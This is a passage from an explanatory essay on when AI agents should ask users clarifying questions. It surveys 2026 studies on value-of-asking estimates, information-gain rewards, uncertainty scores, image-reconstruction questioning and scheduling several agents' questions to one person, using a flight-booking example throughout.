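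One method estimates the value of a question by experiment. The agent continues a conversation from the same point, with the same hidden goal, several times after asking the question and several times without asking it. The question's value is the difference in average success between the two sets of runs. The agent may still ask questions of its own in the second set, so a question it would have asked anyway gets no credit. A small program, the controller, learns to predict these differences, and the agent learns from the same runs. In use, the controller asks only if it predicts a positive value.

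With a small 4-billion-parameter model, this method had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On travel tasks it scored 63.72%, compared with 50.48% for the best rival method and 26.74% for the untrained model. Huang and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing which questions to try out during training. Choosing by expected value gave better results than choosing by information gain in all six settings, and in two of them information gain was worse than no guidance. All the users were simulated.

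Information gain can still be a useful reward for teaching a model to ask questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of other agents. They rewarded each exchange by how much it raised the probability the model assigned to the user's true goal. Across five agents, average success on simulated retail and airline tasks rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered average success to 23.0%.

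Deng and colleagues also varied the maximum number of questions. The success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to more than 21% at intermediate limits, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that unnecessary exchanges distract the agent. Questions could fix only some of the failures. When one agent received the user's full intentions at the start, its success rate was only 18%, compared with 15.4% when it received the vague request and couldn't ask questions.

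Another approach needs no training. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has a model give two scores before each step: its confidence in the action it is about to take, and how incomplete it thinks the request is. A single confidence score would not distinguish a hard task from an unclear one. If the second score is at least 0.5, the agent asks the user for clarification.

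In tests on shopping and household tasks, half of the requests lacked details. Matsnev scored the agents with F1, which combines the share of their questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests they asked about, and has a maximum of 1. Averaged over five models, F1 was about 0.46 for shopping and 0.68 for household tasks, more than 0.2 higher than for two methods that used a single score. But GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests. Average task success over all the benchmarks was also slightly lower, at 27.0% compared with 28.6% for the simplest method, which Matsnev attributes to the extra work in the prompt. These tests also had no real user. When an agent asked about an incomplete request, the system revealed the full original goal.

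This scoring counts a question as correct whenever the request lacks a detail, even if the detail wouldn't change the purchase. An agent built to score well on it might ask what "reasonable" means after B and C had sold out, even though it would book D under either of the two rules above.

The best evidence from real people concerns pictures. M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and trained an assistant to recover them by questioning a simulated user. With one question per missing detail, the assistant recovered 78.2% of them, compared with 27.7% before training. Without questions it recovered only 13.6%, about the same as it did without questions before training, so it had learned to ask better questions, not to guess better. Its questions grew by at least 22 words on average. When the assistant could decide when to stop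 asking, it often stopped too early.

In a later test, 76 people each tried to reproduce six photographs and could stop answering questions at any time. With the trained assistant, their pictures were closer to the originals, and they needed fewer questions and less time. So training on simulated users can help real ones, at least when they know what they want, as these participants did because they had the target photograph in front of them.

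### Many agents, one person

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else is waiting for the user's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that send questions to the same person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. While an agent waits, it can search old records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on it. If the agent finds the answer, it withdraws the question.

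An agent with other work to do may be right to ask sooner. If the booking agent also has to arrange a hotel, it can ask the user about travel time first and look at hotels until she replies. If it has nothing else to do, it might do better to check her past bookings before interrupting her. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses her time.

Wang and colleagues also prove that agents can't rank their questions correctly by looking at each task separately. In their example, an urgent question has a 75% chance of being answered by the records, and a less urgent one has a 10% chance. If these are the only two questions, the person should answer the urgent one first. But if there is also a third question that only the person can answer, the person should start with the less urgent one. The records will probably answer the urgent question in the meantime,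 leaving the person free for the third.

Their method for coordinating the questions estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In 864 synthetic cases, its cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking. In a further test, language models carried out the tasks and a script played the human. The method had or tied for the lowest average cost in every setting, but it did no better than always asking when the scripted human was always available and searching was expensive. The method assumes that the person can always give an answer and that every answer is correct.

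### Users who haven't decided

In all of these studies, the question already has an answer when the agent asks it, but real users may not know their answer until they see the options. If the agent asks the flight user how many hours would be reasonable, she might say "6" because it sounds sensible, and the agent would book C. She might have chosen B if she had seen that it takes 7 hours and costs €40 less. Booking C would still count as a success under both rules, because they treat her answer as a limit she already had.

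The agent can avoid this problem by showing her B, C and D with their times and prices. She can then choose one without inventing a general limit, though the agent learns less for next time.

Questions can also steer an undecided user. "Would you travel two hours longer to save €40?" and "Would you pay €40 to arrive two hours sooner?" describe the same choice between B and C. Someone who says no to any change would end up with C after the first question and B after the second. The formula for the value of asking doesn't account for this, since it treats either answer as the user's true preference. Listing the flights side by side, with no default, should reduce the problem, but the agent still decides which flights to list and in what order.

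Finally, the agent's questions can each pass the second rule and together still defeat the purpose of delegating. The flight request also leaves open the seat, the luggage, the fare conditions and more. Suppose the agent asks ten questions, each of which takes €1 worth of the user's attention and has an answer worth slightly more. The questions take €10 worth of attention in total. If she could have booked the flight herself in 15 minutes, that would have taken only €6.25 worth of her time, at €25 an hour. The agent should therefore compare the attention the whole conversation would take with the effort of her doing the job herself, and ask the most valuable questions first in case she loses patience.

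If the airline allows free cancellation for a day, the agent may not need to ask. It can book C and tell her that B would save €40 and that D would save two hours. She has to reply only if she wants a different flight, though this makes C the default.
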